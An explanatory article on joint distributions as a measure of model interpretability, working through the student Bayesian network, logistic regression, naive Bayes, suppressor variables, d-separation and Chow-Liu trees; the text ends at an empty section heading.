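# Joint distributions as a measure of model complexity, and why deep networks are hard to factorise

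## What does a joint distribution say about how hard a model is to understand?

Machine learning models turn data into predictions. For example, a model might use a loan application to estimate the probability of default, or the opening words of a sentence to guess the next one. Some models fit on a page and a person can work through them by hand, while others contain billions of fitted numbers and even their builders cannot trace how they produced a given prediction. Researchers call the degree to which people can understand a model its *interpretability*, but they have not agreed on how to measure it.

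One possible measure of how hard a model is to understand is based on the *joint distribution* of its variables, which gives the probability of every combination of values they can take together. The measure depends on how many variables the distribution has and whether it splits into small pieces. By this standard, a regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, is simple. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of direct dependencies with a probability table for each variable, is manageable. Deep networks are the hardest of the three to understand. They include recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step while carrying a vector of numbers forward, and transformers, the design behind current language models.

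### The terms, on one example

A *variable* is anything that can take more than one value. Koller and Friedman's textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation* uses an invented example with five variables, called the student network. The course is easy or hard, the student's intelligence is high or low, the grade is A, B or C, and the score on a standard admissions test is high or low. The professor never remembers her students, so she looks up the grade and then writes a strong or weak letter of recommendation. A predictive model predicts one variable, the *outcome*, from others, the *features*. For a recruiter who wants to predict the student's intelligence, intelligence is the outcome, and the grade, score and letter are features.

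Two of the five variables are enough to show most of the vocabulary.

| | Low score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence | 0.665 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| High intelligence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.725 | 0.275 | 1 |

The four inner cells are the joint distribution of intelligence and test score. The totals are the *marginal* distributions, the probabilities of each variable ignoring the other. A *conditional* distribution gives the probabilities of one variable for a fixed value of another. For example, the chance of a high score is 0.24 / 0.30 = 80% among highly intelligent students and 5% among the rest. Two variables are *independent* when learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Every cell then equals its row total times its column total. If intelligence and test score were independent, the cell for high intelligence and a high score would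 be 0.0825, but it is 0.24, almost three times as large.

The most important idea for the measure is *conditional independence*. In the student network, the chance of an A is about 24% after a low test score and 67% after a high one. But if the recruiter already knows that a student is highly intelligent, the chance of an A is 74% whatever the score. The score provides information about the grade only through intelligence, so grade and score are conditionally independent given intelligence, although they are not independent. Koller and Friedman point out that this is an assumption, and that it fails if, for instance, some students are good at timed exams.

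Two features *interact* when the effect of one on the outcome changes with the value of the other. In a hard course, 50% of highly intelligent students get an A, against 5% of the others. In an easy course, the figures are 90% and 30%. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski) defines the interaction of two features as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Compared with a student of low intelligence in a hard course, high intelligence alone adds 45 percentage points to the chance of an A, an easy course alone adds 25, and the two together add 85, so the interaction is 15 points. The size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure the effects. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the separate effects sum to 5.04 and the joint effect is 5.14, so the interaction nearly disappears. Features can interact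 even if they are independent of each other, as difficulty and intelligence are in the student network.

### How long the table gets

A full table for the student network has 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 cells. The probabilities must sum to one, so 47 of them are free and determine the last. A table for *n* binary variables has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers. Ten variables need 1,023 numbers, twenty need about a million, and thirty need about a billion.

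Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, consider black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, for which a complete table of a model's outputs has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. They compare this with the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is too strong. Physicists usually put that number near 10⁸⁰, and the table would reach it only for images of about 266 pixels. But even for 100 pixels, the table is too long for anyone to read.

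The *chain rule* of probability turns any joint distribution into a product. It takes the variables one at a time and conditions each on all those before it. With the initials of the five student variables (S for the test score), it reads:

P(I, D, G, S, L) = P(I) · P(D | I) · P(G | I, D) · P(S | I, D, G) · P(L | I, D, G, S)

Because this is true of every distribution, it doesn't reduce how many numbers are needed. The five terms need 1, 2, 8, 12 and 24 free numbers, which again makes 47, and the last term still contains every variable. Only independence reduces the total. The professor looks only at the grade, so the last term simplifies to P(L | G), which needs 3 numbers instead of 24. Here, to *factorise* a distribution means to write it as a product of terms, called *factors*, that each involve only some of the variables. Factorised this way, the student network needs 15 numbers instead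 of 47. Independent coin tosses are the extreme case, because *n* coins need only *n* numbers, one for each coin's chance of landing heads.

The two parts of the measure can come apart, which is why it needs both. A hundred independent coins make a distribution with many variables that splits completely. Three variables with no independence among them make a small table that does not split at all. For Bayesian networks a single count covers both parts. *Quantifying the Privacy Risks of Learning High-Dimensional Graphical Models* (2019) defines the complexity of a network as its number of free numbers:

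C = Σᵢ (number of value combinations of the parents of Xᵢ) × (number of values of Xᵢ − 1)

The *parents* of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing directly at it, and a variable without parents counts as having one combination of parent values. Each extra variable adds a term to the sum. Extra parents increase the sum more, because each one multiplies a term.

The ideal factor has two variables, because a person can understand a dependency between two variables from a small table or a single plot. *The Stochastic complexity of spin models* (2017) gives pairs a special role in explanation because they reduce complicated statistical dependencies to direct links between variables. However, it also argues that pairwise models are not always simple.

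### Why small pieces might be easier to understand

The case for linking joint distributions to human understanding goes back to the invention of Bayesian networks. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, observed that the probabilities that are easy to read from a joint table are hard for people to judge, and vice versa. Finding the probability of a single proposition from a table means adding up half the cells, or 24 of them for the chance of a strong letter in the student network, while the probability of a long conjunction is in one cell. But a doctor can readily say how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a certain complication, and hesitates over the probability that a dozen things are all true together. People can also usually say whether two things are related even when they are unwilling to put a number on it. Pearl concluded that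 human knowledge consists of probabilities over small clusters of propositions, with the pattern of dependence more basic than the numbers.

Pearl bases this argument on everyday observation and reports no experiment for it. The student network illustrates his point. The combination of a highly intelligent student, an easy course, a B, a high test score and a weak letter has probability 0.004608. Hardly anyone could say whether that figure is reasonable, but it is the product of 0.3, 0.6, 0.08, 0.8 and 0.4, and a teacher could have an opinion on each of those. The 0.08, for example, is the share of highly intelligent students who get a B in an easy course. Small factors are also easier to maintain. Adding the grade to the two-variable table above, as Koller and Friedman do, means replacing the whole table with one of twelve cells. In the factorised version, the old factors stay the same and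 only the factor for the grade has to be added.

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument more formal. It counts a system as interpretable to a user who can accurately forecast its outputs. Checking this in full for *n* binary variables means going through 2ⁿ cases. The paper therefore requires each variable to be independent of all the others given its immediate neighbours, so that a reader can study one step of the reasoning without going back through the rest. It also uses the old psychological estimate that people can handle about seven variables at once, give or take two. On this view, a large model can be understood only if it factorises, and each factor must be small enough for a reader to handle at once.

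Barbiero and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to prediction. If the outcome is conditionally independent of the inputs given a short summary of them, a reader can ignore the inputs and check a far smaller table from summary to outcome. The paper treats sparsity and modularity, which the field has long valued, as means to this end. These properties resemble the two parts of the measure. Sparsity, as *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes it, limits the number of non-zero parameters, which can leave few enough variables for a person to analyse. Modularity, in the definition that *NeurCAM* (2024) adopts, means that a user can interpret a meaningful portion of the prediction process independently of the rest.

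*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proves a related theorem about tasks with D features. A person can verify a model in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if some set of fewer than D concepts keeps all the relevant information and translates soundly into the person's own terms. The bound is loose, since replacing 100 features with 99 such concepts is enough to meet it.

The requirement about translation matters more than the bound. A short summary is easy to produce, and Barbiero and colleagues list deep networks among the models that can produce one. But a deep network does not guarantee that a person knows what the numbers in the summary stand for, and counting variables or factors cannot show whether a person knows this.

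### Lipton's three senses of transparency

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay which argues that people use the word "interpretable" for several different properties. He distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent:

- *Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
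- *Decomposability* applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- *Algorithmic transparency* applies to training. For a linear model one can prove that the fitting procedure converges to a unique solution, and for deep networks there is no such guarantee.

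*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, still sorts its models by these categories and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

The measure based on joint distributions comes closest to simulatability, since a person can only step through a model that is small or that comes in small pieces. The match is imperfect because the measure captures the size of a model rather than the work of using it. Lipton notes that a decision tree may have a huge number of nodes even though any single prediction follows one short path from root to leaf. The measure has no bearing on algorithmic transparency, because a joint distribution contains no information about the fitting procedure.

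Decomposability is the term most likely to mislead, because it sounds like factorisation. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) brings the two closer by describing decomposability as the ability to break a model into parts and then explain the parts. Lipton's criterion, however, is about meaning. If the five student variables are renamed X₁ to X₅ and the key is thrown away, the distribution still factorises into the same 15 numbers, but no part of it has an intuitive explanation any more. Conversely, the full table of 48 cells, with its labels intact, does not split into factors, yet each cell describes a recognisable kind of student.

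Surveys that apply Lipton's senses of transparency to whole families of models support part of the ranking. Belle and Papantonis class neural networks with several layers as opaque, and regressions and Bayesian networks as transparent if they stay small and use variables their readers understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise describes Bayesian models as transparent in all three senses, but notes that they can lose the first two if their variables are overly complex. These classifications support the gap between deep networks and the rest, but not placing regressions above Bayesian networks, because both surveys put those two in the same class.

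There is even some reason to doubt that order. According to *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022), the joint contribution of as few as four or five predictors in a regression is very hard to interpret unless the predictors are independent. Each coefficient describes what happens when one predictor changes while the others stay fixed, but few real cases fit that description when predictors tend to change together.

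## How much of the joint distribution does a regression describe?

A regression is short partly because it leaves out most of the joint distribution. The chain rule splits the joint distribution of some features X and an outcome Y into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

A regression models only the second part, the probabilities of the outcome given the features. It does not model how common each combination of features is, or how the features depend on each other. *Logistic regression*, the usual choice for an outcome with two values, sets the log-odds of the outcome equal to a weighted sum of the features.

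Suppose we want to predict the letter in the student network from the other four variables. Storing the letter's term in the chain rule as a table takes 24 numbers. A logistic regression needs 6: an intercept, one coefficient each for intelligence, difficulty and test score, and two for the grade, which has three values. The regression doesn't describe the distribution of the four features, which takes another 23 numbers. Replacing the letter's table with the regression therefore reduces the total for the joint distribution from 47 numbers to 29.

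In this example, the professor looks only at the grade, so the intercept and the two grade coefficients can reproduce her behaviour exactly, and the other three coefficients are zero. If she also considered the test score, but only for students with a B, the six coefficients would no longer be enough.

*Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) uses the standard names for the two approaches. A *discriminative* model describes only P(Y | X), and a *generative* model describes the joint distribution. With the joint distribution, the recruiter can work out the probability of any variable from any others, even if the test score is missing. The regression can predict only the letter, and only for a student with all four features on file.

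### Where the outcome appears in the formula

Write y for the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, and x₁ to xₙ for the features. Logistic regression assumes:

log [P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

If s stands for the right-hand side, solving for the probability gives P(y | x) = exp(y·s) / (1 + exp(s)), which holds for both values of y. Taking logarithms and adding log P(x) gives the log of the joint distribution:

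log P(x, y) = β₀y + β₁x₁y + … + βₙxₙy − log(1 + exp(s)) + log P(x)

In logistic regression, every term that depends on the outcome is either the intercept term β₀y or a product of the outcome and one feature. In this sense the model has the ideal pairwise form, and a reader can study each feature's link to the outcome separately.

The last two terms don't contain y, but they can involve all the features at once. The term log P(x) can because P(x) is the joint distribution of the features. The term log(1 + exp(s)) makes the two probabilities sum to one, and it does not split into one-feature terms even if the features are independent. So the part of the distribution that involves the outcome has the pairwise form, but the joint distribution as a whole may not.

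### Naive Bayes leads to the same formula

*Naive Bayes* is a generative model that assumes the features are conditionally independent given the outcome. Under this assumption, as Terner and colleagues show, Bayes' rule turns the log-odds into a sum:

log [P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x)] = log [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | y = 1) / P(xᵢ | y = 0)]

The assumption happens to hold for a recruiter who predicts intelligence from the grade and the test score. Before the recruiter sees either, the odds of high intelligence are 0.3 to 0.7, which is a log odds of −0.85. 80% of highly intelligent students get a high score, compared with 5% of the rest, so a high score adds log 16 = 2.77. 74% of highly intelligent students get an A, compared with 20% of the rest, so an A adds log 3.7 = 1.31. The total log odds are 3.23, which is a 96% probability of high intelligence.

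A binary feature has only two possible contributions, and a straight line can pass through any two points. The same model is therefore a logistic regression:

log-odds of high intelligence = −3.53 + 4.33 × (high score) + 2.43 × (grade A)

The contribution of a normally distributed feature is a straight line if the feature's spread is the same in both classes. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) notes that this condition is necessary for naive Bayes to be a fair counterpart to logistic regression. If the spreads differ, the contribution is a curve, but there is still one term per feature.

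With 20 binary features, naive Bayes describes the whole joint distribution in 41 numbers, because it factorises the distribution into P(y) and one two-variable factor per feature. Logistic regression has 21 numbers but does not describe the distribution of the features, which can take up to 1,048,575 more.

Naive Bayes and logistic regression give different coefficients when the features are not independent given the class. If two features are near-copies of each other, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, while a regression can share the weight between them. Terner and colleagues propose a hybrid that keeps the log ratios of naive Bayes but fits a weight to each one, so naive Bayes is the special case in which every weight equals one. They note that the best weight is sometimes negative, which means that evidence favouring a class on its own can count against it when combined with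 other evidence. Naive Bayes has an advantage on small samples. In a comparison by Ng and Jordan, it approached its final error rate with less data than logistic regression, although logistic regression had the lower final error rate.

### What interactions add

The formulas so far have no interactions on the log-odds scale. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) give the general definition in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*. A set of features interacts in a function if the function is not a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature of the set. For example, sin(x₁ + x₂) contains an interaction because it is not the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. If three features interact, so does every pair among them.

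A regression can include interactions as extra terms, such as a coefficient for x₁x₂. The number of possible terms grows quickly. With 20 binary features, it is:

| Terms in the regression | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Intercept and single features | 21 |
| Also all 190 pairs | 211 |
| Also all 1,140 triples | 1,351 |
| All orders up to 20 | 1,048,576 |

The last figure is 2²⁰, the number of rows in a full table for the outcome. A regression with every interaction is equivalent to that table and has as many parameters, so a regression saves parameters only by leaving terms out.

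An interaction between two features corresponds to a three-variable factor in the joint distribution, because the factor also includes the outcome. A single plot can show this interaction, with the two features on the axes and colour representing the effect on the outcome. An interaction among three features doesn't fit in one such plot.

### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model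 that classified them as low-risk could have led hospitals to send them home.

The researchers could have repaired the neural networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not find out what other such patterns these contained. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could correct the problem by changing one coefficient.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a *generalised additive model*, which replaces each straight line βᵢxᵢ with a curve fᵢ(xᵢ), and added terms for pairs:

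log-odds of death = β₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The method first fits the curves, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. It keeps as many pairs as improve predictions on held-out data. Here it kept 10, so the whole model consisted of 56 plots.

One of the plots again showed asthma lowering the risk, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. The plots for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain raised the same suspicion, though nobody on the original project had noticed these patterns. Age and cancer are a good example of an interaction. Risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

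Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Logistic regression scored 0.843, the additive model without pairs 0.854 and the model with pairs 0.858. Two methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. Most of the gain over logistic regression came from the curves rather than the pairs. The comparison doesn't show that the readable model was the most accurate overall, because it didn't include the neural network from the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data.

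The number of variables matters even when a model splits into small pieces. A second dataset in the same study covered hospital readmissions and had 3,956 features, and the model fitted to it had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues presented only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

### How researchers use these models now

The current standard version is the *explainable boosting machine*, which builds each curve from many small decision trees. It works through the features in turn, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors, and then adds selected pairs of features in the same way. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies it to the sideways movement of ground in earthquakes, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) applies it to loans. *Value-oriented policy distillation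 for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes fitting the most accurate model first and then letting an expert remove or add terms, much like the repair of the asthma term, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

One doubt about stopping at pairs is that a term in two features can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the fitted surfaces are often so irregular that practitioners cannot compare them with what they know, and proposes restricting each surface to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, this model was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs. Counting the variables in a factor does not capture this problem, because a smooth surface and a jagged one both involve two features.

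The other doubt is whether a model limited to pairwise interactions is accurate enough. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), explainable boosting machines can include interactions of three or more features but typically don't need them. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) gives artificial examples where they do. When the outcome was based on the sine of a sum of two features, a machine limited to pairs had an error of 0.10, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1. With three features in the sum, its error was 0.98. On the three-feature task, another method had an error of 0.09 without the limit and 0.95 with it, so the limit was responsible.

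On real data, the unrestricted method reduced the error by 32% for aircraft wing noise, but made no clear difference for concrete strength or diabetes progression. The method was developed on these same datasets, so the results may overstate how well it works.

### A feature that only cancels noise

A feature's coefficient or curve may not describe how that feature relates to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model has to correct each reading for the patient's age. The model therefore gives age a non-zero weight, even though the disease is equally common at every age. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*.

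For example, suppose the outcome y and a disturbance d are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is a noisy measurement of the outcome, x₁ = y + d. The second is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d.

| y | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best possible prediction from x₁ alone is right 75% of the time, because the outcome can take either value when x₁ = 1. The best prediction from x₂ alone is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ equals the outcome in every row, so the perfect linear formula has weights of 1 and −1. These are equal in size, even though x₁ measures the outcome and x₂ is unrelated to it.

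More data would not make the second weight disappear, because the best possible model needs it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for a version with normally distributed noise in both features. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, then:

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

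The second weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. Wilming and colleagues use variances of 0.8 and 0.5 in their plots. With those variances and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of the second weight to the first is −1.01, so the irrelevant feature has slightly more weight, in absolute value, than the relevant one.

The student network also contains a suppressor, course difficulty. Difficulty is independent of intelligence, so 30% of students are highly intelligent in both easy and hard courses. But among students with an A, 56% are highly intelligent in easy courses and 81% in hard ones. A regression that predicts intelligence from grade and difficulty therefore gives a hard course a positive coefficient. Difficulty improves the prediction only because it helps to interpret the grade, but someone who saw only the coefficient might wrongly conclude that intelligent students in this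 example choose harder courses.

### Reading a short formula when features are correlated

The formula x₁ − x₂ could also come from data in which the two features are independent and x₂ really is evidence against the outcome. Haufe and colleagues stress that the same weights have completely different meanings in the two cases. The cases differ in P(X), which a regression leaves out. A non-zero weight on sex in a hiring model is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may use sex to predict how well someone will work, or to remove a difference between men and women from some other feature.

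*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that additive models also give weight to suppressors, so using curves and pairs of features doesn't solve the problem. Clark and colleagues' March 2026 slides about this work give examples from a model of hospital deaths. One feature had a curve that was not flat, although the feature carried no information about death. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. In the pneumonia study, Caruana and colleagues had similarly warned that adding or removing a feature and refitting the model would change the plots of the features correlated with it.

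One remedy is to report each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of its weight. In the four-row example, the covariance with the output, x₁ − x₂, is 0.25 for x₁ and zero for the suppressor, x₂. Clark and colleagues extend this idea to curves. The calculation requires data on how the features vary together, which is some of the information the regression left out. The covariance also doesn't show how much the model depends on a feature. The zero for x₂ correctly indicates that it has no association with the outcome, but removing x₂ from the model would still cut its accuracy from 100% to 75%.

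*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) goes too far in claiming that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. Anyone can calculate x₁ − x₂ for a new case, so the formula remains simulatable in Lipton's sense. But the reader can't infer from the weights alone how the features relate to the outcome in the world. Haufe and colleagues are more moderate and accept that a model with few features at least leaves fewer of them to investigate.

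A regression does not describe the distribution of its features, which limits what the measure can show about it. Six coefficients are enough to predict the letter, but interpreting them may require some of the 23 numbers that describe the features. A deep network trained to predict the letter from the same features would leave out the same 23 numbers, so the omission does not remove the regression's advantage. The omission does matter when comparing a regression with a Bayesian network, because the Bayesian network includes the features' distribution. The student network's 15 numbers cover all five variables, and only 3 of them are for the letter, half as many as the regression uses.

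## How does the Markov property shrink a Bayesian network?

A *Bayesian network* consists of a graph and a set of probability tables. Each node of the graph is a variable and each arrow is a direct dependency. No path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In the student network, arrows run from intelligence and difficulty to the grade, from intelligence to the test score, and from the grade to the letter.

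A Bayesian network needs fewer parameters when arrows are missing. *The Bayesian Network Representation* defines what missing arrows mean through the *local Markov property*, under which each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. A variable's *descendants* are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows. The test score, for example, has intelligence as its only parent and has no descendants, so once the recruiter knows a student's intelligence, the difficulty, grade and letter carry no further information about the score.

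The Markov property excludes a variable's descendants because they can still give information about it once its parents are known. For example, a grade's parents are the student's intelligence and the course's difficulty, and its descendant is the professor's recommendation letter. A highly intelligent student in a hard course has a 50% chance of an A, but if a recruiter who knows this also sees a strong letter, the chance rises to 71%.

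### From the chain rule to 15 numbers

The chain rule works for any order of the variables, so we can choose one that puts parents before their children. Such an order always exists because the arrows form no loops. The variables that come before a given variable then include all its parents and none of its descendants. By the Markov property, the variable is independent of the other earlier variables given its parents, so those others drop out of its term.

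| Variable | Variables before it | Numbers needed | Parents | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (I) | none | 1 | none | 1 |
| Difficulty (D) | I | 2 | none | 1 |
| Grade (G) | I, D | 8 | I, D | 8 |
| Test score (S) | I, D, G | 12 | I | 2 |
| Letter (L) | I, D, G, S | 24 | G | 3 |
| Total | | 47 | | 15 |

The grade saves nothing, because both variables before it are its parents. They have four combinations of values, and each needs two free numbers for the three possible grades. Two thirds of the saving comes from the letter. The result is:

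P(I, D, G, S, L) = P(D) · P(I) · P(S | I) · P(G | I, D) · P(L | G)

The same argument works for any Bayesian network:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

Koller and Friedman also show that, conversely, any distribution that factorises this way satisfies the local Markov property for that graph. The independence assumptions and the short product are therefore equivalent.

We can count the free numbers with the formula for C given earlier. If all *n* variables are binary and none has more than *k* parents, the total is less than n · 2ᵏ. With at most three parents each, 30 binary variables need no more than 223 numbers, while the full table needs over a billion. A 31st variable adds at most 8 numbers to the network but doubles the length of the table.

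### The same distribution can have a larger network

The figure of 15 depends on the order in which the modeller adds the variables. Koller and Friedman rebuild the student network in the order letter, test score, grade, intelligence and difficulty. The letter and the score are correlated because both reflect intelligence, but intelligence comes later in this order, so the score needs an arrow from the letter. The grade then needs arrows from both. The graph has seven arrows instead of four, and its tables need 23 numbers. With the order letter, difficulty, score, intelligence and grade, arrows connect all but one pair of variables, and the tables need 31 numbers.

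All three networks describe the same distribution, so the size of a network is only an upper limit on how many numbers the distribution needs. A poor ordering of the variables can make a simple distribution look complicated. Koller and Friedman recommend putting causes before effects, which tends to produce fewer arrows.

### Reading independence off the graph

A reader can work out from the arrows alone which variables carry information about each other. It is enough to understand three patterns.

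In a *chain*, such as intelligence → grade → letter, the middle variable blocks the connection once its value is known. A weak letter on its own lowers the probability of high intelligence from 30% to 14%. But if the recruiter has a transcript showing a C, the probability is 7.9% with or without the letter. The grade *screens off* the letter from intelligence. Because the letter has no other connection to the network, the grade also screens it off from difficulty and the test score.

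In a *fork*, such as grade ← intelligence → test score, the two outer variables are also independent once the common cause in the middle is known. This is why the score adds nothing about the grade once the recruiter knows the student's intelligence. A chain and a fork with the same middle variable imply the same independence, so data on the three variables can't show which is right. An arrow in a Bayesian network therefore doesn't have to point from cause to effect.

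In a *collider*, such as intelligence → grade ← difficulty, the rule is reversed. Intelligence and difficulty are independent until the recruiter learns the grade, and then they become dependent. Among students with a B, 17% are highly intelligent, but this falls to 8% if the course was easy and rises to 34% if it was hard. A hard course accounts for the B, so the recruiter has less reason to blame low intelligence. This is called *explaining away*, and it is also why difficulty acted as a suppressor variable in the regression above. Learning a descendant of the collider, such as the letter, has a similar but weaker effect. After a weak letter, the probability of high intelligence is 11% for an easy course and 17% for a hard one.

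The textbook section *Belief Networks* gives an example of explaining away between two variables with no direct connection, smoke and tampering. Either a fire or tampering can set off a heat alarm, the alarm makes people leave the building, and an unreliable observer reports that they are leaving. A fire also produces smoke. Without a report, smoke and tampering are independent. The probability of tampering is 2% at first and 40% after a report. If someone then sees smoke, the probability falls to 3%, because a fire now explains the report. If there is no smoke, it rises to 50%.

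The general rule for longer paths is *d-separation*. A path between two variables is open if two conditions hold:

- For each collider on the path, we know the value of the collider or of one of its descendants.
- We don't know the value of any other variable on the path.

If no path between two variables is open, they are conditionally independent given what we have observed. This is true for every distribution that factorises according to the graph. In the student network, the path from test score to difficulty runs through intelligence and the grade. It is closed at first because the grade is a collider. Observing a C opens it, and a high test score then raises the probability of a hard course from 63% to 76%.

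The graph shows which variables are related, and Pearl considered these relationships more basic to human knowledge than the numerical probabilities. Checking a connection by hand is laborious in a large network because there may be many paths, but Koller and Friedman give an algorithm whose running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

### The Markov blanket

The *Markov blanket* of a variable is the set of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given its blanket, the variable is independent of everything else in the network, including more distant descendants. The blanket of the letter is the grade alone. The blanket of intelligence is the grade, the test score and the course difficulty, which is included because of explaining away.

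Predicting one variable requires only the values in its blanket. A recruiter who knows a student's grade, test score and course difficulty can ignore the letter, and in a network with a thousand variables could ignore almost all of them if the blanket were equally small. However, this works only if every value in the blanket is available. If the grade is missing, the letter is useful again. A blanket can also be large, as in naive Bayes, where the blanket of the class contains every feature.

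### Factors with more than two variables

Each factor contains a variable and all of its parents, so it can involve more than two variables even though each arrow joins only two. In the student network, the factor for the grade has three variables. A binary variable with *k* binary parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, which is 8 for three parents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty.

The alarm in *Belief Networks* shows why two arrows can't always stand for two separate effects:

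| | No tampering | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No fire | 0.0001 | 0.85 |
| Fire | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Each cell is the probability that the alarm sounds. Tampering makes a false alarm likely, but in a real fire it makes the alarm less reliable, so no single number could describe its effect in both cases. The graph shows that fire and tampering both affect the alarm, but the reader needs the table to see how they combine.

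Some large tables can be described with fewer numbers. *Belief Networks* gives the example of a robot that either goes outside or fetches coffee. Whether the robot gets wet depends on rain only if it goes outside, and on whether the cup is full only if it fetches coffee. With three parents, the full table needs 8 numbers, but a decision tree that splits first on what the robot is doing needs 4. The graph has the same three arrows in both cases, so counting parents alone overstates how complicated this factor is.

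### Trees and the Chow–Liu algorithm

If no variable has more than one parent, every factor has at most two variables. If the edges also connect all the variables, the graph is a tree, which needs 2n − 1 numbers for *n* binary variables. Naive Bayes is a tree with the class as the root and every feature as its child.

Few real distributions are exactly trees. In 1968, Chow and Liu found a way to calculate the tree that comes closest to a given distribution. Their algorithm measures the strength of each pairwise dependency by its *mutual information*:

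I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. Mutual information is zero if the two variables are independent, and otherwise it is the average number of bits of uncertainty about one that learning the other removes. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Calculate the mutual information of every pair of variables.
2. Go through the pairs from the strongest to the weakest. Join each pair with an edge unless the edge would close a loop.
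3. Choose any variable as the root, point all edges away from it, and fill in each table from the data.

The method gives the best possible tree because each edge reduces the error by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. Beygelzimer and Rish (2002), in *Approximability and the Effective Width of Probability Distributions*, measure the error by *information divergence*, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from the true distribution using the approximate one. For a tree, the divergence is a constant minus the sum of the mutual information along its edges, so the best tree is the one with the largest sum.

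Ten variables can form 100 million possible trees (nⁿ⁻² for *n* variables), but the algorithm only has to compare 45 pairs of variables. Pérez, Inza and Lozano state in *Efficient Approximation of Probability Distributions with k-order Decomposable Models* that, once the mutual information is available, the time to find the best tree grows with the square of the number of variables.

In the student network, the algorithm keeps these four pairs:

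| Pair | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Grade and letter | 0.52 |
| Intelligence and test score | 0.43 |
| Intelligence and grade | 0.20 |
| Difficulty and grade | 0.10 |

These are the four connections of the original network. The tree is the best approximation with pairwise factors. It needs 13 numbers instead of 15, and its edges account for 97% of the total dependence among the five variables. But the grade can now have only one parent, so the tree has no table that combines intelligence and difficulty, and it cannot represent explaining away. In the tree, a student with a B has a 17% chance of being highly intelligent whether the course was easy or hard. The correct figures are 8% for an easy course and 34% for a hard one.

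### Why a compact network can be slow to query

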